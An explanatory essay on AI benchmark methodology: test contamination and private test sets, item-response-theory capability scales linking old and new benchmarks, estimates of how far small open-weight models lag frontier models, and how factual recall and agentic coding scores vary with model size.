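A private test can be longer than an exam and stay useful for years, as long as the questions don't leak. They can leak during testing, because a tester usually has to send the questions to the company that runs a frontier model. Zhang, Da and colleagues believed that companies don't usually train on such requests, but they held back some finished GSM1k problems that no company had received. If a later model did well on the main set and worse on the held-back problems, that would suggest a leak.

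A tester can run a 9B model on their own computer, so its developer never sees the questions. Any leak would therefore give an advantage to later models from the companies behind closed frontier models. With a large open-weight model, a tester can keep the questions from the developer by using another company's copy, but some copies are worse than the original, as Artificial Analysis found with GLM-5.2.

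Outsiders can't inspect a private test, so they have to trust the tester's questions and marking. Because the answers on Hugging Face's leaderboard were public, a user noticed that it was rejecting correct ones from Qwen. Outsiders couldn't have found that fault in a private test. Balunovic and colleagues also object that the owners of private tests can give access to some companies and not others. They cite FrontierMath, Epoch AI's set of very hard mathematics problems, to which OpenAI had access.

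Some testers compromise by publishing part of a test. Artificial Analysis publishes a sample of AA-Omniscience, its test of factual knowledge, and keeps most of the questions private. Models score about the same on the sample as on the full test. A developer can still train on questions that resemble the sample, and the fine-tuning experiments on reworded questions suggest that this can raise scores on the private ones.

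Private tests also need replacing when they become too easy to tell new models apart. The GSM1k team expected school arithmetic to reach that point by June 2025, so it promised to publish its problems by then, or sooner if three unrelated open models reached 95%.

### The October 2026 index revision

On 27 October 2026, Artificial Analysis moved most of its Intelligence Index to private tests, and the gap between the leader and the best open-weight model rose from 3 points to 12. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 58 and Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 46. Moonshot had not yet released Kimi's weights, and the best score among models already available to download was 32. Models trained on public tests should fall behind when the questions are hidden, and at first sight the open-weight models did.

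The private or held-out tests make up 60% of the index. They are AA-Briefcase (simulated office projects, 15%), FrontierCode 2.0 (15%), AA-Omniscience (15%), the hard subset of the physics test CritPt (10%) and AutomationBench-AA (tasks in business software, 5%). Anyone can download the other four: Terminal-Bench-Science (15%), Terminal-Bench 4.0 (10%), HLE-Diamond (10%) and GDP.pdf (questions about long professional documents, 5%). For five of the nine tests, Artificial Analysis gave both the top score and the best open-weight score, in per cent:

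| Test | Access | Best score | Best open-weight score | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HLE-Diamond | public | 68 | 37 | 31 |
| Terminal-Bench-Science | public | 63 | 34 | 29 |
| CritPt v2, hard subset | private | 72 | 45 | 27 |
| FrontierCode 2.0 | private | 46 | 28 | 18 |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | public | 67 | 67 | 0 |

The two widest gaps are on public tests. Claude Opus 5.5 leads Kimi K3.1 Pro by 31 points on HLE-Diamond (weighted 10%) and by 25 on Terminal-Bench-Science (weighted 15%). These leads add 3.1 and 3.75 points, nearly 7 of the 12, so the hidden questions can't be the main reason for the wider gap. Terminal-Bench-Science differs from most public tests, though, because it is so new that few models can have trained on it.

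The results of the two coding tests fit the contamination explanation better. Kimi K3.1 Pro has the highest score of any model on the public Terminal-Bench 4.0, but it trails Claude Opus 5.5 by at least 18 points on the private FrontierCode 2.0. But the tests also measure different things, since only FrontierCode scores depend on whether a maintainer would accept the code.

The new tests are harder, and harder tests can widen the gap between models' scores even without contamination. For example, Artificial Analysis dropped the 30 of CritPt's 70 problems that seven frontier models had solved on every attempt. GPT-6 Astra scores 72% on the remaining 40 and Kimi K3.1 Pro scores 45%, a gap of 27 points. If both models also solved all 30 dropped problems, they would score 84% and 69% on the full set, a gap of 15 points. Removing the easy problems would then nearly double the gap.

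Comparing one model's scores at different effort settings shows roughly how much the new index spreads scores apart. Claude Sonnet 5.5 has the same training data at low and at maximum effort, so contamination can't explain much of the difference between its scores. The difference was 20 points on the old index and 29 on the new one. For GPT-6.1 Sol, the difference doubled. If the gap between open and closed models had grown by the same factors, it would have risen from 3 points to between 4 and 6. The remaining 6 to 8 points of the gap on the new index could come from contamination, or from the index's larger share of long tasks that models carry out as agents, at which open-weight models may be worse.

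AA-Omniscience offers a cleaner comparison because the type of question stayed the same. Artificial Analysis removed the 600 questions it had published, along with questions that had become too easy, and added new ones. Scores fell by an average of 2 points, and the median fall was 0.6. The published questions were a tenth of the old test, so a model that did 20 points better on them would have gained only 2 points overall. Models could therefore still have memorised many of the published questions, but any memorisation had little effect on most models' scores.

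Other evidence suggests that open models are catching up faster. Cloutier and colleagues ran large open and closed models on tests typical of each period since 2022 and measured how long open models took to match the closed model that opened the period. Open models took 8.5 months to match OpenAI's o1-preview and 4.8 months to match Claude Opus 4.5. Most of the tests are public, and Cloutier and colleagues warn that developers can easily train towards public tests, though they chose newer ones for the latest period to limit memorisation. Their result is compatible with the wider gap on the new index, because they measured the time taken to match a fixed older model, while the index measures the distance to the current leader.

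The revision also does not show directly how much contamination inflates small models' scores, because the open-weight models in the comparison are far too large for a laptop. Artificial Analysis ranks small open models by the Progress Index instead. On version 4.3 of the Intelligence Index, the one before the revision, Artificial Analysis' *Qwen3.5 9B vs Claude Sonnet 4.6* gives the small model 14 and Anthropic's mid-sized model 30. Small models would probably score close to zero on some tests in the new version. On Terminal-Bench-Science, most of the open-weight models that Artificial Analysis tried scored under 10%, including models many times the size of Qwen3.5 9B. A model that fails nearly every task scores about the same whether or not it has seen the questions. To detect contamination in small models, testers would need private questions that a 9B model gets right about half the time,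 as the 7B models of 2024 did with the GSM1k problems.

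## Statistical scales that join old tests to new ones

Weak models score near the minimum on any test and strong ones near the maximum, and frontier models now move from one to the other quickly. Epoch AI's *GPT-5 mini* lists a score of 0% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath for the June 2025 version of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, and 12% for GPT-5 mini, released that August. The best score on that tier is now 100%.

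A saturated test can hide a lot of progress. The model o3 scored 98% on the hardest problems in the MATH set, according to Epoch AI's *o3*, and no model on record has scored higher. Yet on Epoch AI's composite scale, the best current model is 26 points above o3, a larger gap than the 20 points between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5.

Schools have a similar problem when they compare pupils who sat different exams. To deal with it, researchers in educational testing developed item response theory, a statistical method that estimates test-takers' ability and questions' difficulty together on one scale. Epoch AI and Artificial Analysis both apply it to language models. Their scales let researchers compare a small model from 2026 with an older frontier model that its developer has withdrawn, even if the two have no test in common.

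### Saturation and floors in one formula

Item response theory usually treats each question separately. Epoch AI applies it to whole tests. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the expected score of a model on a test as

score = σ(α(C − D)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)).

C is the model's capability, D is the test's difficulty, and α is the test's slope. The logistic function σ turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. A model whose capability equals the test's difficulty should score 50%.

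Take two models with capabilities 4 and 6, and three tests with a slope of 1:

| Test difficulty | Model with C = 4 | Model with C = 6 | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 98.2% | 99.8% | 1.6 |
| 5 | 27% | 73% | 46 |
| 12 | 0.03% | 0.25% | 0.2 |

The models are equally far apart in every row, but the difference is obvious only on the middle test, because both models score near the top of the first test and near the bottom of the third.

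The formula also gives the precision with which a score locates a model on the scale. Let p be the expected score. Differentiating the formula shows that p rises with C at the rate αp(1 − p). The standard error of a score on n questions is √(p(1 − p)/n), as before. Dividing this by the rate gives the standard error of the capability estimate:

SE of C = 1/(α√(np(1 − p))).

On a test with 198 questions and a slope of 1, the standard error of a model's estimated ability is 0.14 if the model scores 50%, 0.53 if it scores 98.2% and 1.43 if it scores 99.8%. The gap of 2 between the models in the table is almost nine standard errors of the difference on the test of difficulty 5 but only 1.3 on the test of difficulty 0.

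The slope determines how long a test stays useful. Epoch AI compares two tests of the same difficulty, 145.4 on its scale. ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles, has a slope of 0.21, so a model needs about 13 more points of capability to go from 20% to 80%. WeirdML, which tests machine-learning skills on unusual data, has a slope of 0.08, so a model needs about 35. Epoch AI estimates that frontier models have gained 14 points a year since reasoning models appeared in September 2024. At that rate, they cross the useful range of ARC-AGI in under a year and that of WeirdML in two and a half years. The best score on the first version of ARC-AGI is already 99%.

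### Guessing and wrong answer keys

Real tests rarely run from 0% to 100%. Guessing raises the bottom of the range on multiple-choice tests. At the other end, some questions have a wrong answer in the key, so a model that answers them correctly gets no credit. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, the paper that introduced Epoch AI's method, mention both problems but leave them out of their formula for simplicity. With a floor g and a ceiling c, the formula becomes

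score = g + (c − g)σ(α(C − D)).

Wrong answer keys make strong models look closer to weaker ones than they are. On GPQA Diamond, Qwen3.5 9B scores 80.6% and GPT-5.5 scores 93.5%. If six of the 198 keys were wrong, the ceiling would be 97%. With a slope of 1, the simple formula puts the two models 1.2 units apart, but adding a floor of 25% and a ceiling of 97% puts them 1.8 units apart. Most of the change comes from the ceiling, because GPT-5.5 would be only 3.5 points below it.

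The best GPQA Diamond score in Epoch AI's records is 97%, so the true ceiling is probably at least that high. A model could score well above the ceiling only by matching wrong answers in the key, which it would be unlikely to do often unless it had trained on them.

Faulty marking also lowers the highest score a model can reach. Artificial Analysis found that SciCode's 60-second time limit failed programs that were slow but correct, and raised it to 300 seconds in September 2026. Terminal-Bench 2.1 keeps the previous version's 89 tasks but fixes faults in their instructions and software. Strong models lose more points to such faults, since a weak model would have failed many of the affected tasks anyway. A small model can therefore seem to match a frontier model partly because the frontier model cannot score any higher on the test.

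### How shared models link tests

The formula can place two models on one scale without a common test if other models took both of their tests. Suppose that every test has a slope of 1 and that test A has difficulty 0. Turning the formula round gives

C − D = ln(score/(1 − score)).

Suppose test A has difficulty 0. An old frontier model scores 50% on it, so its capability is also 0. A later model takes both A and a newer test B. It scores 88% on A, so its capability is 2. It scores 12% on B, which puts it 2 units below B's difficulty, so B has difficulty 4. A new model takes only B and scores 73%, which puts it 1 unit above B's difficulty, so its capability is 5. The formula predicts that the new model would have scored 99.3% on A and the old model 1.8% on B, so neither test alone could have measured the distance between the two models.

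An error in the middle of this chain affects every later estimate. Suppose leaked questions raised the middle model's score on A from 80% to 88%. Its true capability is then 1.4, the difficulty of B is 3.4, and the new model's capability is 4.4 rather than 5, so contamination on a test the new model never took raised its estimate by 0.6. If newer models are more contaminated on the older tests, as seems likely from their release dates, the scale puts them too far above the old frontier models, and the lag looks too short.

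Real scales have many links, which reduces the effect of any one bad score but doesn't help if most of the links are wrong in the same direction.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Ho and colleagues fitted the formula to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 tests. The scores cover under a fifth of the possible pairs of model and test. Some came from Epoch AI's own runs, which have a consistent set-up, and the rest came from outside sources, where the set-up often varies between models. The method is inexpensive because it uses existing scores.

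The fit starts with every capability and difficulty at 0 and every slope at 1, then adjusts them all to bring the predicted scores close to the real ones. Adding the same number to every capability and difficulty would leave the predictions unchanged, and so would doubling them all and halving the slopes. Ho and colleagues therefore used one of the tests to set the scale's zero and unit. On this scale, GPT-4 has a capability of 1.60, GPT-4o 1.77, o1-mini 2.16, o3 2.51 and GPT-5 2.65.

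The current index uses the same formula with a Bayesian fit, which gives a best estimate and a range of plausible values for each model. Epoch AI rescaled the scores so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet is at 130 and GPT-5 is at 150. Frontier models between those two scores include o1-mini at 137 (September 2024), o1 at 143 (December 2024), Gemini 2.5 Pro at 145 (March 2025) and o3 at 147 (April 2025). The best model is now at 173.

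Epoch AI refits the whole index when it adds new results, so a model's value can shift even if nobody has tested it again. This may be why o1 is at 143 in the table of frontier models and 141 in the comparison with o3. Differences of a point or two between figures from different dates mean little.

Some of the scores come from developers' own reports, which Epoch AI acknowledges may be selective. Epoch AI adds results from its own runs and from independent leaderboards to reduce the bias. The statistical method can't remove score inflation caused by tuning open-weight models to benchmarks, because it uses only the scores.

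### The Progress Index

The Progress Index avoids the Intelligence Index's problem with changing versions. Artificial Analysis estimates it with item response theory, so that models released years apart have a place on the same scale. These were some of the positions in early December 2026:

| Model | Parameters | Progress Index |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | undisclosed | 368 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | far too many for a laptop | 337 |
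| Nanbeige4.3-33B | 33B | 306 |
| Qwen3.8 27B, highest effort | 27B | 303 |
| Qwen3.8 27B, no reasoning | 27B | 262 |
| K2 Horizon 7B | 7B | 263 |
| Gemma 4 31B, reasoning | 30.7B | 254 |
| K2 Horizon 3.7B | 3.7B | 242 |
| MiniCPM5-2B | 2.6B | 221 |
| Qwen3.5 2B, reasoning | 2.3B | 177 |

K2 Horizon 7B scores 9 points above Gemma 4 31B, a model with more than four times as many parameters that Google released only five months earlier. Artificial Analysis also scores Qwen3.8 27B at several effort settings. That model gains 21 points between no reasoning and low effort, 7 between low and medium, and 13 between medium and the highest setting. K2 Horizon's lead over Gemma 4 31B is therefore about as large as the gain from raising Qwen3.8 27B's effort from low to medium.

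With reasoning off, Qwen3.8 27B ties with K2 Horizon 7B, so a reader who ignores the settings could conclude that a 7-billion-parameter model now performs as well as one with 27 billion.

### Lag in days

Raschka uses the Progress Index to measure how far open-weight models lag behind proprietary ones. He counts the days between the first time a publicly available proprietary model matched or beat an open model's score and the release of the open model's weights. Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights came out on 4 November 2026 with a score of 337, 64 days after Claude Fable 5.1 reached that level. The lag keeps growing until a better open model comes out, and by 3 December it was 93 days. Amazon's Ergo, which scores 323, was 175 days behind at its release on 1 December. Raschka puts the lag at release at two to six months for several of the leading open models since 2024. He notes that the labs may have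 had private models at these scores even earlier.

The method uses only the order of the models on the scale, so it would give the same answer if Artificial Analysis squared every score. But the frontier rises in steps, so a tiny difference in score can make a large difference in lag. Suppose that frontier models reach 300 on 1 January and 330 on 1 July, and a small model comes out on 1 September. Its lag is 243 days if it scores 300 but 62 days if it scores 301.

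Raschka's figures give a minimum for K2 Horizon 7B's lag behind the frontier, though not the date when a frontier model first reached the small model's score of 263. Claude Fable 5 had reached 323 by 9 June 2026, so the frontier must have passed 263 by then. K2 Horizon 7B came out on 3 September, 86 days later, so it lagged by at least that long. The real lag is probably much longer, since 323 is 60 points higher than 263.

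Gemma 4 31B allows a rough estimate of the lag because Artificial Analysis has placed it on both of its indexes. In April 2026 it scored 39 on the Intelligence Index, the same as GPT-5 at low effort. K2 Horizon 7B is a little above Gemma 4 31B on the Progress Index, by 9 points, so it may be at about the level of GPT-5 at low effort or slightly higher. o3 had already passed that level in April 2025, based on its score on the August 2025 version of the Intelligence Index. This would put K2 Horizon 7B between 16 and 17 months behind the frontier at its release. If its 9-point lead over Gemma 4 31B puts it above o3, the first frontier model at its level would be the full GPT-5 of August 2025, and the lag would be nearly 13 months.

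This estimate could easily be wrong by several months because it depends on two comparisons on different sets of tests. It is longer than the 6 to 12 months that Epoch AI found for models on a gaming graphics card, as one would expect for a much smaller model. For an average over many tests, it also supports the looser end of the usual claim that small models match the frontier models of "a year or two ago".

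### One number for several abilities

A single scale assumes that a model that is better at one kind of task is generally better at others. Ho and colleagues know this is not always true, but they used one number because it was the simplest approach and they wanted to see whether it worked. On tests with more than 40 scores, their formula explained an average of 81% of the variation in scores. Their capability estimates also predicted the length of tasks models can complete, as measured by the research organisation METR, somewhat better than GPQA Diamond scores did (R² of 0.85 against 0.75). But METR mainly tests frontier models, so this is not evidence that the scale predicts how well small models handle long tasks.

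The formula's errors on some tests follow a pattern. Anthropic's Claude models do better than it predicts on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software bugs, and worse on GeoBench, a test with images. Google's Gemini models do better than predicted on GeoBench. Ho and colleagues suggest that the companies optimise for different abilities.

Small models also have uneven abilities, as Qwen3.5 9B's results on knowledge and programming showed, so their place on a single scale depends on which tests they have taken. Suppose an old frontier model has an ability of 5 at both exams and agent tasks, a small model has 5 at exams and 2 at agent tasks, and every test has difficulty 5 and a slope of 1. If both models take only exams, both score 50% and tie on the scale. If they also take an equal number of agent tests, the small model scores 5% on those. The single ability that best fits its scores is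 then 4.0, one unit below the frontier model's, even though the small model hasn't changed. That estimate predicts 27% on every test, which is too low for exams and too high for agent tasks.

Multidimensional item response theory allows for this by giving each model several abilities. With two, the chance of a correct answer is

σ(a₁θ₁ + a₂θ₂ − d),

where θ₁ and θ₂ are the model's abilities, a₁ and a₂ are the weights the question gives to each, and d depends on its difficulty. Ai2's *BenchMIRT*, from the institute that makes the Olmo models, applied a method of this kind to the answers of 100 models to more than 34,000 questions from 16 tests. Nobody told the program what each test was for, but it found the same two main abilities every time, which Ai2 identifies as safety and general reasoning.

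Some tests measured something other than what their labels suggest. Developers usually count BBQ, a test of social bias, as a safety test, but its scores depended much more on general reasoning. One question is about a grandfather and grandson trying to book a taxi, and a model that confuses the two can answer wrongly without being prejudiced. A small model with a low BBQ score may just be worse at reading the questions.

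Scores on the six reasoning tests, which included MMLU-Pro, GPQA and MATH, mostly followed a single ability. This is a good reason to put scores from different exams on one scale, but not to add long practical tasks to it. The other ten tests were about safety, so the analysis had no data that could show a separate ability for agent work.

Epoch AI publishes separate indexes for mathematics, software engineering and cybersecurity. For example, a model can have a mathematics index of 160 and a general index of 155 if it is better at mathematics than at other areas. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025) uses 18 written rubrics to rate what each question requires of a model, then profiles each model's abilities and predicts its results on new tasks. Because the rubrics determine a question's difficulty, it does not depend on which models answered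 the question. The paper demonstrated the method on 15 models.

### Thin data on small models

Testers run frontier models on nearly every test and small models on far fewer. Epoch AI includes a model in its index only if at least four of its scores are between 10% and 90% after normalization, because scores outside that range give a poor estimate of its ability. Many small models will have trouble qualifying because they score near the minimum on the newest tests, and testers have stopped running many of the older ones. For example, Gemma 4 12B's 5.2% on Humanity's Last Exam would not count towards the four.

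Even a model that qualifies can have a very uncertain position. Epoch AI gives GPT-5 nano, the smallest model in OpenAI's GPT-5 family, an index value of 141, with a 90% interval from 136 to 146. If the true value is 136, GPT-5 nano matched o1-mini and was 11 months behind the frontier when it came out in August 2025. If the true value is 146, the first frontier model to reach its level was o3, and GPT-5 nano was less than 4 months behind.

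The largest study of this problem comes from economics. In *The Price of Intelligence*, Zhu (2026) needed a capability scale for 782 models to measure how fast the price of AI falls when capability stays the same. He had scores from 64 tests, but fewer than five per model on average. The typical standard error was 0.187 for the weakest fifth of the models and 0.084 for the strongest fifth. Weaker models had fewer scores, and this mattered more than saturation, which Zhu had expected to make the frontier harder to measure.

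The Progress Index also has gaps. Artificial Analysis' *極小オープンウェイトAIモデルの比較(≤4B)*, a Japanese page on models of 4B parameters or fewer, has no data for 11 of the 21 evaluations it lists, including spreadsheet analysis, legal work and medical records. The page for models from 4B to 40B lacks data for only two. K2 Horizon 3.7B's score of 242, just 12 points below Gemma 4 31B's, is therefore probably based on fewer tests, especially of long tasks. If it is worse at long tasks, as small models tend to be, the missing results make its score too high.

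A scale can also misestimate a test's difficulty when few models do well on it. Ho and colleagues think their method overestimates the difficulty of the newest tests. Most scores on such tests are close to zero, where the curve is flat, so many difficulty values fit the data about equally well.

### What a point is worth

These scales have no natural zero or unit. K2 Horizon 7B has 263 points and Claude Fable 5.2 has 368, but that does not make K2 Horizon 7B 71% as capable, just as 20 °C is not twice as hot as 10 °C. Differences in temperature are meaningful, however, and the question is whether differences in capability scores are too.

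Epoch AI says that a 10-point rise should in theory be equally impressive anywhere on its scale. In its formula, a model's odds of success on a test, score/(1 − score), equal e^(α(C − D)), so 10 more points always multiply the odds by e^(10α). That factor is about 8 on ARC-AGI, whether the model starts at 100 or at 140, and about 2 on WeirdML.

The equal steps are a property of the formula, though, and another formula can fit the data just as well. Replace each capability C by A = e^C and each difficulty D by B = e^D. The expected score is then

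A^α/(A^α + B^α),

which gives exactly the same predictions for every model and test. Now equal ratios matter, not equal differences, and a frontier that rose in a straight line on the first scale grows exponentially on the second. When Epoch AI launched its index, 5 points corresponded roughly to a doubling in the length of the tasks that models could complete. By that measure, the frontier's steady 14 points a year is a sevenfold increase every year.

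The essay *General capability* makes this objection, arguing that the straight line of Epoch AI's index and the exponential curve of METR's task lengths are essentially the same picture with a different vertical axis, and that neither axis really measures capability. Test scores can't settle which axis is right. The claim that small models are "closing the gap" because the difference in points is shrinking therefore depends on the choice of axis. A gap could stay at 20 points on Epoch's index while growing every year when measured in METR's task lengths.

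Zhu's price study shows the problem with real data. He linked old and new tests through ten "anchor" tests with scores from both before and after July 2024. Developers supplied 40% of the scores on these anchors, compared with 19% on the other tests. He checked whether models from different years scored differently on each anchor even when they were equally capable overall, which could be a sign of contamination. They did on six of the nine anchors he could check, but the cause is uncertain because models from different years also differ in other ways.

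When Zhu dropped the six anchors and refitted the scale, the ranking of the models hardly changed (the correlation between the old and new orders was 0.998), but the distances between models changed a great deal. Taking the capability estimates at face value, the price of a fixed level of capability fell by 59% a year with all ten anchors and by 32% without the six. Zhu's preferred method, which allows for error in the estimates, gave a smaller change, from 40% to 29%, which could have been due to chance. He concludes that agreement on rankings does not justify claims about levels or increments.

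Raschka's lag depends on rankings, so this kind of change should affect it less than it affects a gap in points, but the lag can still shift. For n models, a rank correlation of ρ implies that the average squared change in rank is (1 − ρ)(n² − 1)/6. For the 496 models in Zhu's comparison, this is 82, so a typical model moved about nine places. Nine places can include several frontier releases, and a small model that drops below a few of them can gain months of lag. We also can't tell from a correlation over all 496 models whether the ones that moved were mainly small models with few scores, whose positions were already the least certain.

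## Tests of facts, long tasks and human preference

Alibaba's 4B model rose from 18 to 27 on the Intelligence Index between its 2025 version, Qwen3 4B, and its 2026 version, Qwen3.5 4B. But Artificial Analysis found that its share of correct answers on hard factual questions barely changed, from 12.7% to 12.8%. Scoring each ability separately shows where small models have improved and where they haven't.

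### How AA-Omniscience scores facts

AA-Omniscience asks for short, exact facts, such as the heating value of coal coke to one decimal place. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, describe the original set of 6,000 questions on 42 topics in business, law, health, software, science and the humanities. The model has no tools, and its instructions tell it to answer only if it is confident. Another model marks each answer as correct, partially correct, incorrect or not attempted. If c, p, i and a are the numbers of answers in these four groups, then

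accuracy = c/(c + p + i + a),

hallucination rate = i/(p + i + a),

index = 100(c − i)/(c + p + i + a).

The hallucination rate is the share of questions the model did not get right on which it gave a wrong answer instead of a partial one or an admission that it didn't know. The index subtracts as much for a wrong answer as it adds for a right one. If A is accuracy and H is the hallucination rate, the index equals 100[A − H(1 − A)].

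Qwen3.5 9B has an accuracy of 14.7% and a hallucination rate of 82%, so the formula gives −55. The published figure is −56 because of rounding. The formula also explains why Qwen3.5 4B scored −57, up from its predecessor's −61, although its accuracy was no higher. The hallucination rate fell from 84% to 80%, so the newer model gave slightly fewer wrong answers.

The next table uses scores that Artificial Analysis published in March and April 2026, all in reasoning mode.

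| Model | Parameters | Intelligence Index | AA-Omniscience index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 4B | 4B | 27 | −57 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 9B | 32 | −56 |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 27B | 42 | −42 |
| Qwen3.5 397B | 397B (17B active) | 45 | −30 |
| GPT-5, low effort | undisclosed | 39 | −10 |
| GPT-5, medium effort | undisclosed | 42 | −10 |

Qwen3.5 27B and GPT-5 at medium reasoning effort tie on the composite, but GPT-5 leads by 32 points on the factual index. The 397B model scores only 3 points higher than Qwen3.5 27B on the composite and 12 points higher on the factual index. More reasoning effort raised GPT-5's composite score by 3 points but did not change its factual index.

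Frontier models have since moved much further ahead. In November 2025, GPT-5 at high effort and xAI's Grok 4 had the best accuracy, at 39%. Claude Fable 5.2 now scores 79% on Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*. The two figures come from different sets of questions, but models scored slightly lower on the new set, so the new questions can't explain the rise.

A small model can do well on the index by declining to answer. Jackson and colleagues note that a model that declined every question would score 0, which would have placed it fourth of the 36 models they tested. LFM3-1.7B, which is well below the small size range, now has the third-lowest hallucination rate on the list, at 8%. If it answered 10% of the questions correctly, its index would be 100(0.10 − 0.08 × 0.90), or about +3, well above GPT-5's −10. Developers can evidently train a very small model to admit when it doesn't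 know an answer, so accuracy is a better measure of a model's knowledge than the index.

### Why facts take up parameters

A method of reasoning takes little space to store, because a model that can solve one quadratic equation can solve any number of them. But the year a museum opened can't be worked out from anything else, so a model without access to a reference source has to store it. Li (2026), in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, estimates how much space such facts take up. A founding year between 1500 and 2025 takes log₂ 525, or about 9 bits, and earlier research found that models store roughly 2 to 3.6 bits of knowledge per parameter. At 2 bits, a 9B model has room for 18 billion bits, or 2 billion such years. Storing that many would leave no space to record which museum each year belonged to, or for grammar, reasoning or anything else.

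Li wrote 1,400 factual questions at seven levels of obscurity and tested 93 open models on them, ranging from 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters. Accuracy rose by about 16 points for each tenfold increase in size. Using 100 open models released between September 2023 and June 2026, Li also estimated that accuracy at a fixed size improved by 0.13 points a month. The 95% interval was −0.04 to 0.33, so there may have been no improvement.

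Li compared this with the "Densing Law", an estimate that capability per parameter doubles every 3.5 months. In the fit that included release dates, a tenfold increase in size corresponded to 14.9 points, so a doubling corresponded to 4.5 points (14.9 × log₁₀ 2). If factual knowledge followed the Densing Law, accuracy would rise by 4.5 points every 3.5 months, or about 1.3 points a month, ten times the measured rate. At a fixed size, developers' published scores did rise on other tests, by 2 points a month on GPQA Diamond (30 models) and 0.8 on MMLU-Pro (25 models).

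At these rates, small models that trail a particular frontier model by 16 points would catch up with it in eight months on GPQA Diamond. On Li's factual questions they would need ten years, or four years at the top of the interval. If Li's estimate is right, the usual claim that small models lag by a year or two is wrong for factual recall.

Li's choice of questions exaggerates the effect of size on accuracy. Li used six models of increasing size to sort the questions, placing each question at the level where one model answered correctly and the next smaller one did not, and dropped questions that a smaller model got right and a larger one got wrong. SimpleQA, a separate test of short factual questions, showed the same pattern, with scores at a fixed size rising only 0.03 points a month, but Li had scores for just ten models.

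Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026), in *Predictable Confabulations*, found the same dependence on size without selecting questions by model. They asked 16 dense models, from 1B to 405B parameters, to list ten publications on each of 24 topics. A program then looked up every reference in library catalogues and scored it from 0 (invented) to 1 (fully correct). They fitted the scores with

quality = σ(α log₁₀ P + β log₁₀ S + γ),

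where P is the number of parameters, S is the number of scholarly works on the topic, α, β and γ are constants, and σ is the logistic function from item response theory. The two variables explained 60% of the variation in quality. In three of the four model families, a tenfold increase in parameters raised quality by 0.22 to 0.24. Qwen3 8B scored 0.054, so it invented nearly everything.

Smith and colleagues suggest that models store many facts in overlapping patterns that interfere with one another. A larger model has more room to keep them apart, and a fact that appears often in training is stored more strongly. In their data, models scored 0.08 higher on topics with ten times as many publications, about a third of the gain from ten times as many parameters. A small model can therefore know popular subjects well, and a developer could probably make it strong in one field by repeating that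 field's material in training. It would still know little about obscure subjects outside that field.

In mixture-of-experts models, total parameters matter more for factual recall than active ones. Li found that total size explained 67% of the variation in accuracy, and active size 41%. Gemma 4 26B A4B should therefore roughly match a dense 26B model on factual recall.

### Knowledge and reasoning in HLE-Diamond

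HLE-Diamond makes the same separation within one exam, with 500 questions that mainly need reasoning and 500 that mainly need knowledge. In October 2026, Artificial Analysis reported that Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra both scored 78% on the reasoning half, while Claude scored 58% and GPT-6 Astra 50% on the knowledge half. Claude's 4-point lead on the whole exam therefore came entirely from the knowledge half. Its 8-point lead there is about two and a half standard errors, so it is probably not due to chance.

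A small model whose overall score matched an older frontier model's could have a much better reasoning score and a much worse knowledge score. Artificial Analysis reports both halves, so readers could see the difference. The exam also has 272 questions with images, and a model that can't read images receives only their text but still has to answer them. A text-only small model could therefore score lower just because it can't read images.

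### What looking things up restores

Reasoning mode adds little to factual recall. Li compared 30 models with and without it and found that scores rose by 2.3 points on average and that 18 models improved.

Search tools help more. Hacks/Hackers' *Google's New Benchmark Reveals Wide Gaps in AI Factual Accuracy*, an article for journalists, describes a substantial gap between what models get right with a search tool and what they get right from memory. But a model has to realise that it needs to search. Suppose that a model searches whenever it would otherwise decline or give a partial answer, and that the search produces the right answer 90% of the time. The results for two models with nearly equal knowledge, in per cent of all questions, would be:

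| | Right from memory | Confidently wrong | Searches | Right in the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 9B | 15 | 70 | 15 | 28 |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 16 | 22 | 62 | 72 |

Qwen3.5 9B would gain little from the tool because it so rarely responds "I don't know." A developer can avoid this by making the model search before every factual answer, but replies will be slower. The laptop will also need an internet connection or a large stored library, and some people choose local models so they can work offline.

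Lookup works well for single facts, but it helps less when the model lacks the background to know what to search for. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* (2025) gives the example of a question about "MCP", which in software usually means Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting models to tools. A model that has never learned the term might search for "Multi Client Persistence" and find nothing useful.

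### Terminals, code and tools

Small models do less badly on long practical tasks than on tests of facts, at least on older tests. On Terminal-Bench Hard, a difficult set of command-line jobs, LLMBase lists Qwen3.5 9B at 24.2%, and Artificial Analysis lists GPT-5, a former frontier model, at 27% on low effort. The 9B model came out about seven months after GPT-5. However, low effort was nearly GPT-5's weakest setting, and the 9B model is still far behind GPT-5.5. Gemma 4 31B scored 36%, so more parameters helped here too.

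Results also depend on the kind of agent work. Qwen3.5 9B did much better than gpt-oss-120B at customer support and worse at scientific programming. This may be because a support call has a limited range of actions, while a programming problem can go wrong in many more ways.

Even a model far too large for a laptop can fail almost every task on the newest tests. Cognition's *Introducing SWE-2 Flash* (2026) reports that Inkling-Small, an open model with 276B total and 12B active parameters, scored 0.9% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, which is less than one task out of 66.

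Further training greatly improved Inkling-Small's scores without increasing its size. Cognition, a company that sells coding agents, trained it further to produce SWE-2 Flash, which scored 20.0% on Terminal-Bench 4.0. The training also raised its FrontierCode 2.0 score from 3.2% to 24.0%, about the same as the 23.8% scored by Cognition's SWE-2, a model ten times the size. Cognition both developed FrontierCode and reported these scores, so independent results would be stronger evidence. SWE-2 still scored higher on Terminal-Bench 4.0, at 27.3%.

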